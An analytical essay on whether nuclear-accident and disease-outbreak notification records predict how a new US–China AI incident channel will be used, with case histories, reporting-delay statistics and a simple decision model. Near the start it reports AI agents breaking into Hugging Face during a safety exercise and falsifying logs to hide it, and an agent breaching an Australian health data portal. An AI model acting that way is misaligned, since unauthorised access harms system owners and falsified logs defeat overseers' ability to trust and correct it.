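# What nuclear and health notification records predict for AI emergency reporting between rivals

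## The nuclear and health duties to notify, and the new channel for AI incidents

An emergency notification duty is a state's promise to tell other states quickly about a dangerous event on its territory or under its control. Many states have made this promise for nuclear accidents and dangerous disease events. Parties to the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Early Notification Convention) must warn other states of radioactive releases that may reach them, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear agency. The International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules that members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, require states to report dangerous disease events to the WHO.

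In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel between their governments for AI incidents. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, recalled two recent incidents in its coverage. Nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

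The US–China incident channel is too new to have a record, but the nuclear and health duties to notify have long ones. Whether those records can help predict how the channel will be used depends first on what each arrangement requires a government to do.

### Duties, data exchanges, hotlines and calls for help

Most of the information states share about dangers is routine and falls under no emergency notification duty. Nuclear regulators, for example, report equipment faults and operator errors to the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs jointly with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Other plants learn from these reports, but nobody abroad needs them the same day, so skipping one creates no immediate danger.

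A hotline consists of equipment and an agreement to keep it working, so governments can have one without any duty to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their direct link in 1963 so that their leaders could reach each other in a crisis, but the memorandum that created it does not require either side to send anything.

On the day they adopted the Early Notification Convention, states also adopted a companion treaty on assistance. Under that treaty, a country with a nuclear accident can ask others for experts and equipment, so it expects to gain by speaking up. A country that only notifies may gain nothing, since the benefit goes to neighbours who can now test food or keep children indoors. It may also lose trade, reputation, secrets or a technical lead by reporting. States commit to notifying in advance because a government has reasons to keep quiet after an accident.

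### The Early Notification Convention

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the reactor accident at Chernobyl, and it entered into force on 27 October. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, the treaty needed only three states to consent to be bound, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so by signature alone on the first day. China ratified in September 1987 and the United States in September 1988, so each has been obliged to warn the other of a nuclear accident since October 1988. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, in *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, counts 136 parties, four of them international organisations. North Korea signed in 1986 and promised to apply the treaty provisionally, but it has never ratified.

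Under Article 1, the duty to notify applies when an accident meets four conditions. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape, the release must have crossed an international border or be capable of crossing one, and the release must be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The list covers any nuclear reactor, wherever it is located; fuel-cycle and waste plants; the transport and storage of nuclear fuel or waste; radioisotopes in medicine, industry, farming and research; and radioisotope power sources in space objects. It does not include nuclear weapons.

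The Convention does not define that last phrase by a dose or a quantity of radioactivity. The state where the accident happens must judge whether it applies, at the moment when it knows least about what the plant is releasing. The word "could" favours early warning, but a reluctant government can dispute the "significance" of a release. A reactor core can melt inside an intact containment building without creating any duty to notify, so long as nobody expects a significant release across a border. When Italy ratified in 1990, it objected that states should notify every accident, including those with purely domestic consequences. Saudi Arabia had made the same complaint the year before, but the text stayed the same.

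Once the trigger is met, the Convention requires the state to "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any states that the release affects or may affect, but not other countries. In a short first message, the state reports the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state may send this message directly or through the IAEA, which must then inform the other parties, its own member states and any other country at risk.

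Fuller information must follow "promptly", and Article 5 lists what goes into it:

- the facility involved, the assumed or established cause and how the accident may develop
- the make-up of the release, including its quantity, composition and effective height as far as practicable
- the weather and water conditions that forecasters need to predict its path
- the results of environmental monitoring
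- protective measures outside the site, taken or planned
- how the release will probably behave over time

The notifying state must send updates at appropriate intervals until the emergency ends. It may mark what it sends as confidential, and it must answer an affected state's follow-up questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. Each party names a competent authority and a point of contact, and the contact points must be reachable at all times. Nearly all the technical information on the list helps a neighbour decide whether to shelter people or stop the sale of milk, and very little of it would help a competitor build a better reactor.

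The Convention requires states to act "forthwith" and "promptly" but sets no deadline in hours, so a government that waits a day can say it was checking its facts. It also sets no penalty. Parties in a dispute over the treaty must first consult, and if they haven't settled it within a year, either can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. A party may opt out of that last step, and at least 25 have, including China, Russia, France, India, Israel and Pakistan. A state that China failed to warn could therefore complain, publish its own measurements and refuse Chinese food exports, but it could not use the Convention to bring China before a court without China's agreement.

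### The International Health Regulations

The health rules are tighter in almost every respect. They set a deadline, include a checklist, and allow the WHO to ask questions on its own initiative. They also differ in who receives the report. A state with an outbreak notifies the WHO through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that must be reachable around the clock, and the WHO confidentially tells other countries what they need to know.

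Article 6 requires a state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an outbreak or similar event that endangers other countries and may need a coordinated response. The 24 hours run from the state's own assessment rather than from the first case, so a government that delays the assessment also delays the deadline. An annex expects national authorities to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, which makes the intended total about three days from when they receive the report. After the first notice, the state must keep sending details such as case definitions, laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths.

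How a state decides whether an event qualifies is the subject of Annex 2. For four diseases it has nothing to decide, because even one case obliges it to report: smallpox, polio from wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. Another group, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, must always go through a set of four questions. So must anything else of potential international concern, including illness of unknown cause. The questions, which make up the Annex 2 test, are these:

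1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify if it answers yes to at least two of the four questions. Prompts under each question narrow the room for interpretation. On seriousness, the state considers whether the number of cases or deaths is large for the place and time, and whether it needs outside help. An unknown agent, or a disease the country had eliminated, counts towards "unusual". On trade and travel, the state considers, among other things, whether foreign officials or the international press have already asked for information.

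Because any two criteria are enough, the test catches events that a single threshold would miss. A small cluster of unexplained illness in a town that exports shellfish may have killed no one, and so fail the question on seriousness, but it can still be notifiable because it is unusual and likely to provoke import bans. The fourth question also makes the duty to report strongest when other countries are most likely to close their borders, which is when disclosure does the most harm to the reporting country. The drafters tried to reduce that harm by requiring states that significantly disrupt travel or trade in response to an outbreak to give the WHO their public health reasons.

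The WHO does not have to wait for the affected state to report an event. Under Article 9 it may take account of reports from other sources, which in practice means news stories, doctors' networks, laboratories and other governments. A state that finds evidence of a risk outside its territory, such as an infected traveller arriving from abroad, is supposed to tell the WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable. Before acting on any of these reports, the WHO must ask the government where the event is allegedly happening to verify it. That government has 24 hours to give an initial reply or acknowledgement and to supply whatever information it has. If it turns down the WHO's offer to assess the event together, the 2005 text lets the WHO share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it.

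A health ministry that hides an outbreak may receive a letter from the WHO that it must answer, and other governments may learn of the outbreak anyway. The nuclear Convention does not put this pressure on a state that stays silent. Even under the health rules, there are no fines and no court has compulsory jurisdiction. Disputes go to negotiation, to the WHO's Director-General or to arbitration that both sides accept.

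In June 2024 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body of member states, amended the Regulations, which contain the strictest notification duty in existence. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", along with provisions on financing and a committee to follow implementation. They kept the 24-hour rule and the two-out-of-four test. They took effect for most states in September 2025, but not for the United States, one of the two governments that agreed on the AI channel, which had rejected them that July on grounds of national sovereignty. By Washington's account, its withdrawal from the WHO itself took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after it gave notice. States are bound by the Regulations through WHO membership, and a non-member has to accept them separately, so it is now open to dispute whether the United States still has a duty to report outbreaks.

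### The US–China incident channel

The proposed channel grew out of a looser agreement. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each side notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty, and that the US trade representative kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks.

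*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, offers a possible motive for the channel. It cites a CNN report of 18 September that an American military analyst's chatbot had wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. According to CNN, US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst caught the mistake. The commentary acknowledges that neither government has connected the incident to the channel, and the link rests only on the dates.

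Both governments announced the result within a week, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted the two texts side by side. In the White House fact sheet of 25 September, the countries agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government's readout of 26 September uses the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". Both texts also announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The rest of the agreement on AI is a couple of sentences long.

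The published wording is weaker than Bessent's proposal, which called for notification and set a threshold for it, though a vague one (a national security event). The published wording includes neither, and it commits the two governments to building a channel but not to using it. Among existing arrangements between states, it most resembles the 1963 hotline, and it falls short of an emergency notification duty like those in the nuclear and health rules.

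In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the agreed channel as a direct way for the two governments to warn each other when something serious happens. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, which is routine data exchange. In Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported his view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. "Prompt" is about as exact as the nuclear Convention's "forthwith", but "able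 to" describes an option, whereas the Convention uses a binding "shall".

Nobody has said publicly what would trigger an alert, and suggestions differ widely. Paul Triolo, a China and technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Bessent has spoken of later talks on how to respond to uncontrollable agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

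If a break-in like the one at the Australian health portal had happened in China, it would meet Triolo's test and might well fail Chan's. Both men mean a spillover incident, one that reaches outsiders' systems, property or people. An agent that escapes its operators' control but never leaves the developer's own network is a contained incident, which would fit Bessent's list but neither Triolo's test nor Chan's. The Annex 2 test exists to settle such disagreements before an incident happens, and the channel has no equivalent. Huxiu treats the unsettled question as one of power, asking who decides that a threat to national security is serious and whether one side can set the threshold alone.

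It is nearly as unclear who would answer an alert. On 28 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said that Bessent and He would lead the dialogue under the existing economic and trade consultation mechanism and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The dialogue's leaders are therefore trade negotiators. Neither side has publicly named an office for the channel, and EconoTimes noted that public statements also do not explain what happens after an alert. The nuclear and health systems, by contrast, require a duty officer's address. Triolo thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps within existing AI safety institutions.

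Another difficulty is that a private developer is the first to have the facts of an AI incident, whereas a health ministry can send its own doctors to an outbreak. Neither published text mentions developers. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the talks that the American side meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information, but the agreed wording includes nothing of that kind. Triolo thinks both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

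Some specialists prefer a limited arrangement. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a narrow, voluntary channel without enforceable commitments, maintained through regular non-emergency exchanges between officials. It would cover shared risks such as malfunctions, loss of control and misuse by non-state actors, and leave plainly hostile acts by a state to other channels. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' military maritime talks, because they think such contacts survive when meetings are regular and the scope stays narrow. A modest channel that works is worth having, and may be all the present relationship allows. But under a voluntary arrangement, a government that hesitated to report an incident would have no legal duty to do so.

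Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September agreement, warned that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, endorsement by leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Events in the autumn have so far supported that warning. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent reported afterward an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks contained it. Reuters' report of his remarks, published in The Straits Times as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, does not mention the terms of the incident channel.

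On 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the next round would be on 27 November and that officials were still working out the agenda and participants. It is not established whether the round took place or, if it did, what it settled. The last confirmed development is the September agreement to set up a channel, with no public trigger, contact office, deadline or rule for companies.

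## What states did when they had a nuclear accident or an outbreak to report

The Early Notification Convention has been in force for forty years and the revised health rules for nineteen. To compare accidents and outbreaks before and after these agreements took effect, we need to know when each event began, when the government learned of it, when it told other countries, who noticed first, and what the government stood to lose by reporting it. Governments seldom publish when they learned of an event, so outsiders usually infer the date from what local officials did.

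### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Soviet officials knew within hours and evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on the 27th, but they told no foreign government. On the morning of 28 April, contamination on a worker's shoes set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The Swedes ruled out a leak of their own and asked Moscow. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, the Soviet news agency TASS acknowledged an accident in a few sentences. No general treaty yet required the Soviet Union to report it.

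By contrast, Japan's nuclear regulator informed the IAEA of the Fukushima Daiichi accident on the day it began, 11 March 2011. An earthquake and tsunami had cut the plant's power, and the government declared a nuclear emergency that evening. Japan could hardly have kept quiet, since it had to evacuate people near the plant while the world's television crews were covering the tsunami. Dozens of countries then restricted imports of Japanese food, though they would probably have done so whoever had reported the accident. Japan was less forthcoming in early April, when the plant's operator released low-level contaminated water into the sea to free up storage space. South Korea complained that nobody had warned it.

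In 2017 European laboratories detected radioactivity in the air that no government had accounted for. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, by Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, reconstructs what happened. On Monday 2 October a laboratory in Italy reported ruthenium-106 in the air over Milan. Ruthenium-106 is a product of nuclear fission with a half-life of about a year, and nobody had detected it in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl. The reading was at least a hundred times the typical detection limit of such laboratories. The Italians alerted the Ring of Five, an informal network through which scientists in 22 countries exchange measurements. Laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported ruthenium-106 the same day, and within two more days several national authorities had published notices.

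The IAEA then acted roughly as the Convention's drafters would have wanted. On 7 October it asked all 43 of its European member states for their data and for any known source. All of them sent measurements, but none reported an accident or a known source. On 9 October the authorities in Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk, two Russian regions in the Urals, ruled out a release on their territory. On 21 November Russia's weather and environmental monitoring service announced that it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September, before the Italian alert. Mayak, a large nuclear complex in that area, immediately denied being the source. In December Russian officials suggested that the source was a satellite that had burned up with a radioactive battery on board. In January 2018 a Russian institute invited foreign experts to help find the source, and their second meeting, in April,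 ended without an agreed explanation.

In July 2019, Masson and colleagues worked out the source of the ruthenium, largely by elimination. A damaged reactor would have released many radioactive substances, but the filters held almost nothing besides ruthenium. Hospitals treat eye tumours with ruthenium-106, but in such small quantities that a great many sources would have had to melt at once. The isotope decays too quickly to be useful in a satellite battery, and space agencies had no satellite missing. That left a plant that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. The pattern of concentrations pointed to the southern Urals and possibly to the Mayak plant there, where the release may have happened during work on a radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy. The study used more than 1,300 readings from 176 stations in 29 countries, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak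 as source of ruthenium release*. European regulators had separately run weather simulations backwards from the measurements to locate the release, according to the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group's *2017* page on the episode.

Outsiders detected this release in less than a week but took nearly two years to publish a well-supported attribution, which Russia had already denied. The Soviet government, by contrast, had admitted the Chernobyl accident within hours of the Swedish inquiry. The reactor was still burning, so more radioactivity would have kept arriving abroad. In 2017 the cloud had largely passed within two weeks, so a government that kept up its denial faced no new evidence from the air.

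It is also uncertain whether anyone broke the Convention. The highest European reading, in Romania, was 0.176 becquerels per cubic metre (one becquerel is one atomic decay per second), and Masson and colleagues judged even that level harmless. The state responsible could therefore argue that its release wasn't significant enough to report. But whoever lost control of that much material can't have been sure on the first day that the cloud would be harmless when it reached Romania.

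### Disease outbreaks

The 24-hour deadline in the health rules is much older than the 2005 revision. From 1951 the WHO's regulations required states to report cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* recounts that the WHO had no power to enforce this and that governments often kept quiet because they feared excessive restrictions on travel and trade. Some countries that had reported outbreaks had suffered for it. Uneven compliance during outbreaks of cholera in Peru in 1991, plague in India in 1994 and Ebola in Zaire in 1995 led the WHO's members to begin the revision, according to *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, a briefing note on the economic consequences of such restrictions.

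Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in southern China while that revision was under way. On 11 February 2003 the Chinese health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to the WHO. The day before, rumours of deaths in Guangdong province had appeared on ProMED, a service through which doctors and scientists share news of outbreaks. The ministry later dated the start of the outbreak to 16 November 2002, 87 days before its report. China had broken no rule, because the regulations then in force did not cover unknown diseases. Later in February an infected physician travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the virus to international travellers. China had already told the WHO by then, so its brief notice evidently didn't give Hong Kong's hospitals enough information to act on. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced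 Lags*, SARS reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated 30 to 100 billion dollars.

SARS pushed governments to finish the new rules, which took effect in June 2007. Their first large test was a new strain of H1N1 influenza in Mexico in the spring of 2009. The WHO's regional office saw local press reports of an unusual respiratory illness and asked Mexico about them. Mexico quickly confirmed the outbreak in mid-April, before laboratories had established that the virus was new. *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* gives 25 April as the date on which the WHO's Director-General declared the first public health emergency of international concern. Mexico did what the 2005 rules require of a state that has received an inquiry, but it was answering the WHO's question rather than raising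 the alarm itself.

China's handling of COVID-19 is the best documented case, and its details matter because people often summarise it as plain concealment. The main account is *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an expert group convened by the WHO's Director-General. On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. A Chinese business news site reported on one of them the next morning. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the story and emailed the WHO asking for more information. The WHO's monitoring system found a machine translation of the story on the outbreak-reporting service ProMED. That afternoon the Wuhan commission published a bulletin about 27 cases, which the WHO's office in China also noticed.

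The WHO therefore learned of the outbreak three times on 31 December, each time without a notification from the Chinese government. Its regional office asked for information on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January. National health officials briefed the WHO on 44 cases that same day, and the WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

The delay in this first exchange was short by the standard of the Regulations, which give a government about three days to assess an event and notify. Four days passed between the Wuhan notices and the briefing. If the authorities knew enough to start assessing when the notices went out, China was about a day late, but it answered the formal request on time. An unexplained cluster of severe pneumonia plainly met the Annex 2 test, so there was little to debate about whether to notify.

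The later delays did more harm. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but no sequence was public until 11 January. Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan on 13 January. Chinese officials shared a fuller list of cases on 16 January, and on 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people. Wuhan had few restrictions on movement until it locked down on 23 January. In its companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the Panel wrote that information about cases became available too slowly and that some of the duties to share it were too vague. The 2005 rules set exact requirements for the first notification but much looser ones for later reports.

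Assessments of the episode differ in emphasis. The Panel blamed the alert system more than China, calling the Regulations a "conservative instrument" that constrained rapid action, and it credited Wuhan's clinicians with spotting the disease promptly. *The Lancet Commission on lessons for the future*, an inquiry convened by the medical journal, listed the lack of timely notification first among the failures of international cooperation. Lothar Wieler, who chaired the official committee reviewing the Regulations, wanted a closer look at the notification and verification rules to understand why some countries were reluctant to report early, according to Devex's *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies*. The value of a report also depends on whether governments act on it. After the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, most governments did little through February,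 which the Panel called a lost month.

South Africa, by contrast, reported a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus to the WHO on 24 November 2021, after its laboratories identified it in samples taken that month. Two days later the WHO named it Omicron. By then Britain had suspended flights from several southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States followed within days. Dutch scientists soon found that the variant had been in the Netherlands before South Africa reported it. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in sequencing.

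### The cases compared

The table leaves out accidents at military sites, such as those at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and Nyonoksa in 2019, because secrecy about weapons changes the incentives to report. Its account of what each government stood to lose is partly inference, since few governments have explained a delay.

| Case | Event began | Government knew | Told other states or the responsible agency | First to notice | What it stood to lose |
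|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union | 26 April 1986 | Same day | 28 April, in the evening | Soviet officials; abroad, a Swedish nuclear plant | Prestige, trust in its reactors |
| SARS, China | 16 November 2002 | Unclear; before the report | 11 February 2003 | Local doctors; abroad, readers of online rumours | Trade, travel, public calm |
| H1N1, Mexico | Early 2009 | By mid-April | Mid-April 2009, after an inquiry | Local press, then WHO monitoring | Tourism, trade |
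| Fukushima, Japan | 11 March 2011 | Same day | Same day | Japan | Food exports, trust in its reactors |
| Ruthenium-106, probably Russia | Late September 2017 | Unknown | Never acknowledged | Italian laboratory | Reputation, liability |
| COVID-19, China | December 2019 | 30 December at the latest | Local bulletin on 31 December; WHO briefed on 3 January | Wuhan doctors; abroad, Taiwan and ProMED | Travel, trade, public calm |
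| Omicron, South Africa | November 2021 | Shortly before the report | 24 November 2021 | South African laboratories | Flights, tourism |

In the seven cases, only Japan and South Africa warned others before anyone abroad had noticed. Mexico answered promptly once the WHO asked. The Soviet Union, and China on both occasions, gave an official account only after outsiders had learned of the event another way. No state has acknowledged the ruthenium release.

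States reported late in both cases that predate the modern rules, Chernobyl and SARS, and promptly in three of the five later cases. Seven famous cases are too few to show that the treaties made the difference, and the list omits any releases or outbreaks that nobody outside the country noticed. Japan could hardly have hidden a wrecked nuclear plant with or without a convention. The most useful comparison is between China's two outbreaks, because the country is the same and the diseases are similar. In 2003 the WHO waited nearly three months from the first known case for an official report, and in 2020 it waited about a month. News also travelled much faster in 2020, so the new rules can explain only part of the improvement.

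The rules changed what an international agency could do with a rumour. In January 2020 the WHO could formally question Beijing on the basis of a news story, and Beijing had to answer. The IAEA put a similar question to 43 states in 2017 and received their measurements, but none admitted to being the source. An inquiry works when the state can't plausibly deny that something has happened on its territory. China couldn't, because Wuhan had published a bulletin. A state can more easily deny being the source of a radioactive cloud that has already blown across a continent.

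### What it cost to report

A government deciding whether to report an outbreak has to guess how others will react. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop (2017) argues in *Provoking Barriers* that states have reasons to conceal outbreaks as long as other governments cannot credibly promise not to impose excessive trade and travel barriers. An outbreak always costs something in medical care and lost work. Border closures that do little to stop the disease add a loss that the country could have avoided, or at least postponed, by not reporting.

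During the 2009 H1N1 outbreak, the WHO recommended against trade and travel restrictions on the grounds that they would not stop the virus, but 47 states, roughly a quarter of its membership, imposed them. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argued that governments use such barriers as political cover. A minister who closes the border appears to be doing something, and voters are unlikely to blame him for the harm to Mexico. If that is right, better scientific advice won't remove the penalty for reporting an outbreak, because governments are responding to their own publics. Having to justify a barrier to the WHO is a mild sanction when the barrier is popular at home.

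South Africa lost flights in December 2020 when it announced the variant later named Beta. It reported Omicron less than a year later, knowing that it would probably lose flights again, so a government can evidently accept the penalty more than once. But South Africa's scientists worked in laboratories that share sequences internationally. A government in that position gains little from silence, because its own researchers or a laboratory in Europe would soon publish the same finding.

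Reporting can also benefit the state that reports. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, a study of meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002, starts from the observation that a report can provoke restrictions but also bring medical help, including vaccines. The balance between the two varies by event. A poor country with a meningitis epidemic needs vaccines that others can supply, whereas China in 2003 and Russia in 2017 had little to gain from foreign assistance.

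### Reporting speed across hundreds of outbreaks

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) measures reporting speed over a much larger set of events than the famous cases. The team took outbreaks from the WHO's bulletin and searched three informal reporting systems for mentions of each: ProMED; a Canadian government service that scans the world's news; and HealthMap, which does much the same automatically. This let them date the first symptoms or hospital visit, the moment anyone recognised an outbreak, and the first public report. The start date was known for 347 outbreaks. The researchers excluded laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks, foodborne illness and single cases, so their figures describe natural epidemics.

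The median outbreak took 20 days to discover and 32 days to reach the public. The WHO published its own report after a median of 49 days, since it generally needs laboratory confirmation and the consent of the country concerned. These periods run from the first patient, so a long delay doesn't prove a breach, but they show how long an outbreak can go on before the legal deadline for reporting starts to run.

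The study by Kluberg and colleagues extended a 2010 study by Chan and colleagues, which applied the same method to outbreaks up to 2009. Chan's team found that outbreaks took a median of 23 days to be discovered and 32 to be publicly reported, and that these times were falling by 7.3 percent and 6.2 percent a year. With data through 2014 added, the annual improvement fell to 5.5 percent for discovery and 2.5 percent for public reporting. Part of that slowdown would be expected as the easy gains run out.

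Kluberg and colleagues compared outbreaks before and after 15 June 2007, when the 2005 rules took effect. Using regression, they estimated that the daily chance of an undiscovered outbreak coming to light was 84 percent higher after that date (hazard ratio 1.84, 95 percent confidence interval 1.44 to 2.35). The daily chance of public reporting was 18 percent higher, but the confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.49, so there may have been no change.

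They then moved the dividing line to June of other years. If the legal change had caused the improvement in discovery, the contrast should have been sharpest at 2007. It was sharpest at 2005, with a hazard ratio of 2.01. The SARS epidemic, the spread of the internet and preparations for the coming rules are all plausible reasons, but these data can't separate their effects. After 2007, the average number of outbreaks that took more than 117 days to reach the public did fall, from 2.4 a year to 0.75.

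Some of the evidence is more favorable to governments and the Regulations. Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, separated official announcements from those of other sources and found that the official ones had become faster over the period they studied. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* examined how far WHO reports lagged behind ProMED and associated the adoption of the 2005 rules with a smaller gap. The paper lists as a limitation that the gap dropped sharply in 2003, the year of SARS, and that this drop may have produced a spurious result. Here too, much of the improvement came before the law changed.

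A more recent study, *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, covers the region with the slowest reports. Across 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019, the time to detect them fell while the time to notify rose. Three years is a short period, and an average for 47 countries may hide large differences between them. Still, like the global study, it found that detection has improved more reliably than notification.

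### Unable or unwilling to report

Slow reports have two broad explanations, and it is often hard to tell which applies in a single case. One is that some governments lack the doctors and laboratories to identify an outbreak. Saudi Arabia announced Middle East respiratory syndrome about three months after the first patient sought help, because it had no definitive laboratory diagnosis. Guinea did not recognise its 2014 Ebola outbreak for several months, and by then the disease was spreading towards the capital. Kluberg and colleagues, who cite both cases, found that the median time to a public report was 43 days in Africa and 19 in the Western Pacific. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* questioned field epidemiologists, who named shortages of staff, diagnostic tests and time as major obstacles. They also described political and bureaucratic obstacles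 between local offices and the capital.

Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) uses data on the timeliness of outbreak reporting from 1996 to 2014 and finds evidence that governments report late partly because they are unwilling to report, not only because they are unable to. Intent is hard to observe in such data because governments don't record that they are concealing an outbreak, so a researcher has to infer it from which outbreaks were reported late. Still, the finding is consistent with the individual cases. The Soviet Union knew about the Chernobyl explosion the day it happened, and Wuhan's health officials had written their notices before anyone abroad asked.

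Differences between political systems give some support to the same view. Among the outbreaks that Kluberg and colleagues studied, the quarter in the most democratic countries took a median of 17 days to be discovered and 23 to be publicly reported. The quarter in the least democratic countries were discovered sooner, at 10 days, but publicly reported later, at about 32. Subtracting medians gives only a rough idea of the lag between discovery and report, and Kluberg and colleagues saw no noteworthy trend across types of government. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* did find shorter reporting lags where the press was freer and more people used the internet. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* also found an association with civil liberties. Journalists and online discussion may speed up reports by making silence pointless, so open governments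 could report sooner without being more honest than closed ones.

Better laboratories therefore address only part of the delay. *Concealing Disease* concludes that building surveillance capacity is essential but may not be enough, and that policy must also reduce the economic and political harm to states that report. The 2005 rules have done little to reduce that harm. During Mexico's influenza outbreak, 47 states ignored the WHO's advice, and twelve years later governments were again closing their borders to the country that had reported first.

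## How a prediction about AI follows from the past record

No government in the nuclear and health record had an AI incident to report, so a prediction about AI needs an argument to connect the two. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States mostly report a dangerous event when they expect others to find out anyway, or when they need help.
2. States delay when reporting is costly and outsiders are slow to detect the event.
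3. AI incidents resemble nuclear accidents and outbreaks closely enough for the same motives to apply.
4. So rivals will report some AI incidents to each other and hide others.

The first two premises generalise from how governments have behaved, and the known cases fit them well. Most of the disagreement is about the third. The conclusion is hard to dispute but vague, because almost any future would include some reports and some concealment. A useful prediction has to specify which incidents a government is likely to report, so the first two premises need to be more precise.

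### A model of the decision to report

The following model is only an illustration. A government reports an event when

B + p × L > C

where

- B is the benefit of reporting, such as getting help or avoiding a misunderstanding
- p is the chance that outsiders find out if the government keeps quiet
- L is what the government loses if they do
- C is the disclosure cost, or what the government loses by reporting

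The formula compares reporting with keeping quiet. A government that reports gains B and loses C. If it keeps quiet, it loses L only if outsiders find out, which has probability p, so its expected loss is p × L. Reporting is the better choice when B − C is greater than −(p × L), which rearranges to the formula. L and C overlap. If foreign laboratories expose a hidden outbreak, the country loses trade just as if it had reported, and it also loses trust.

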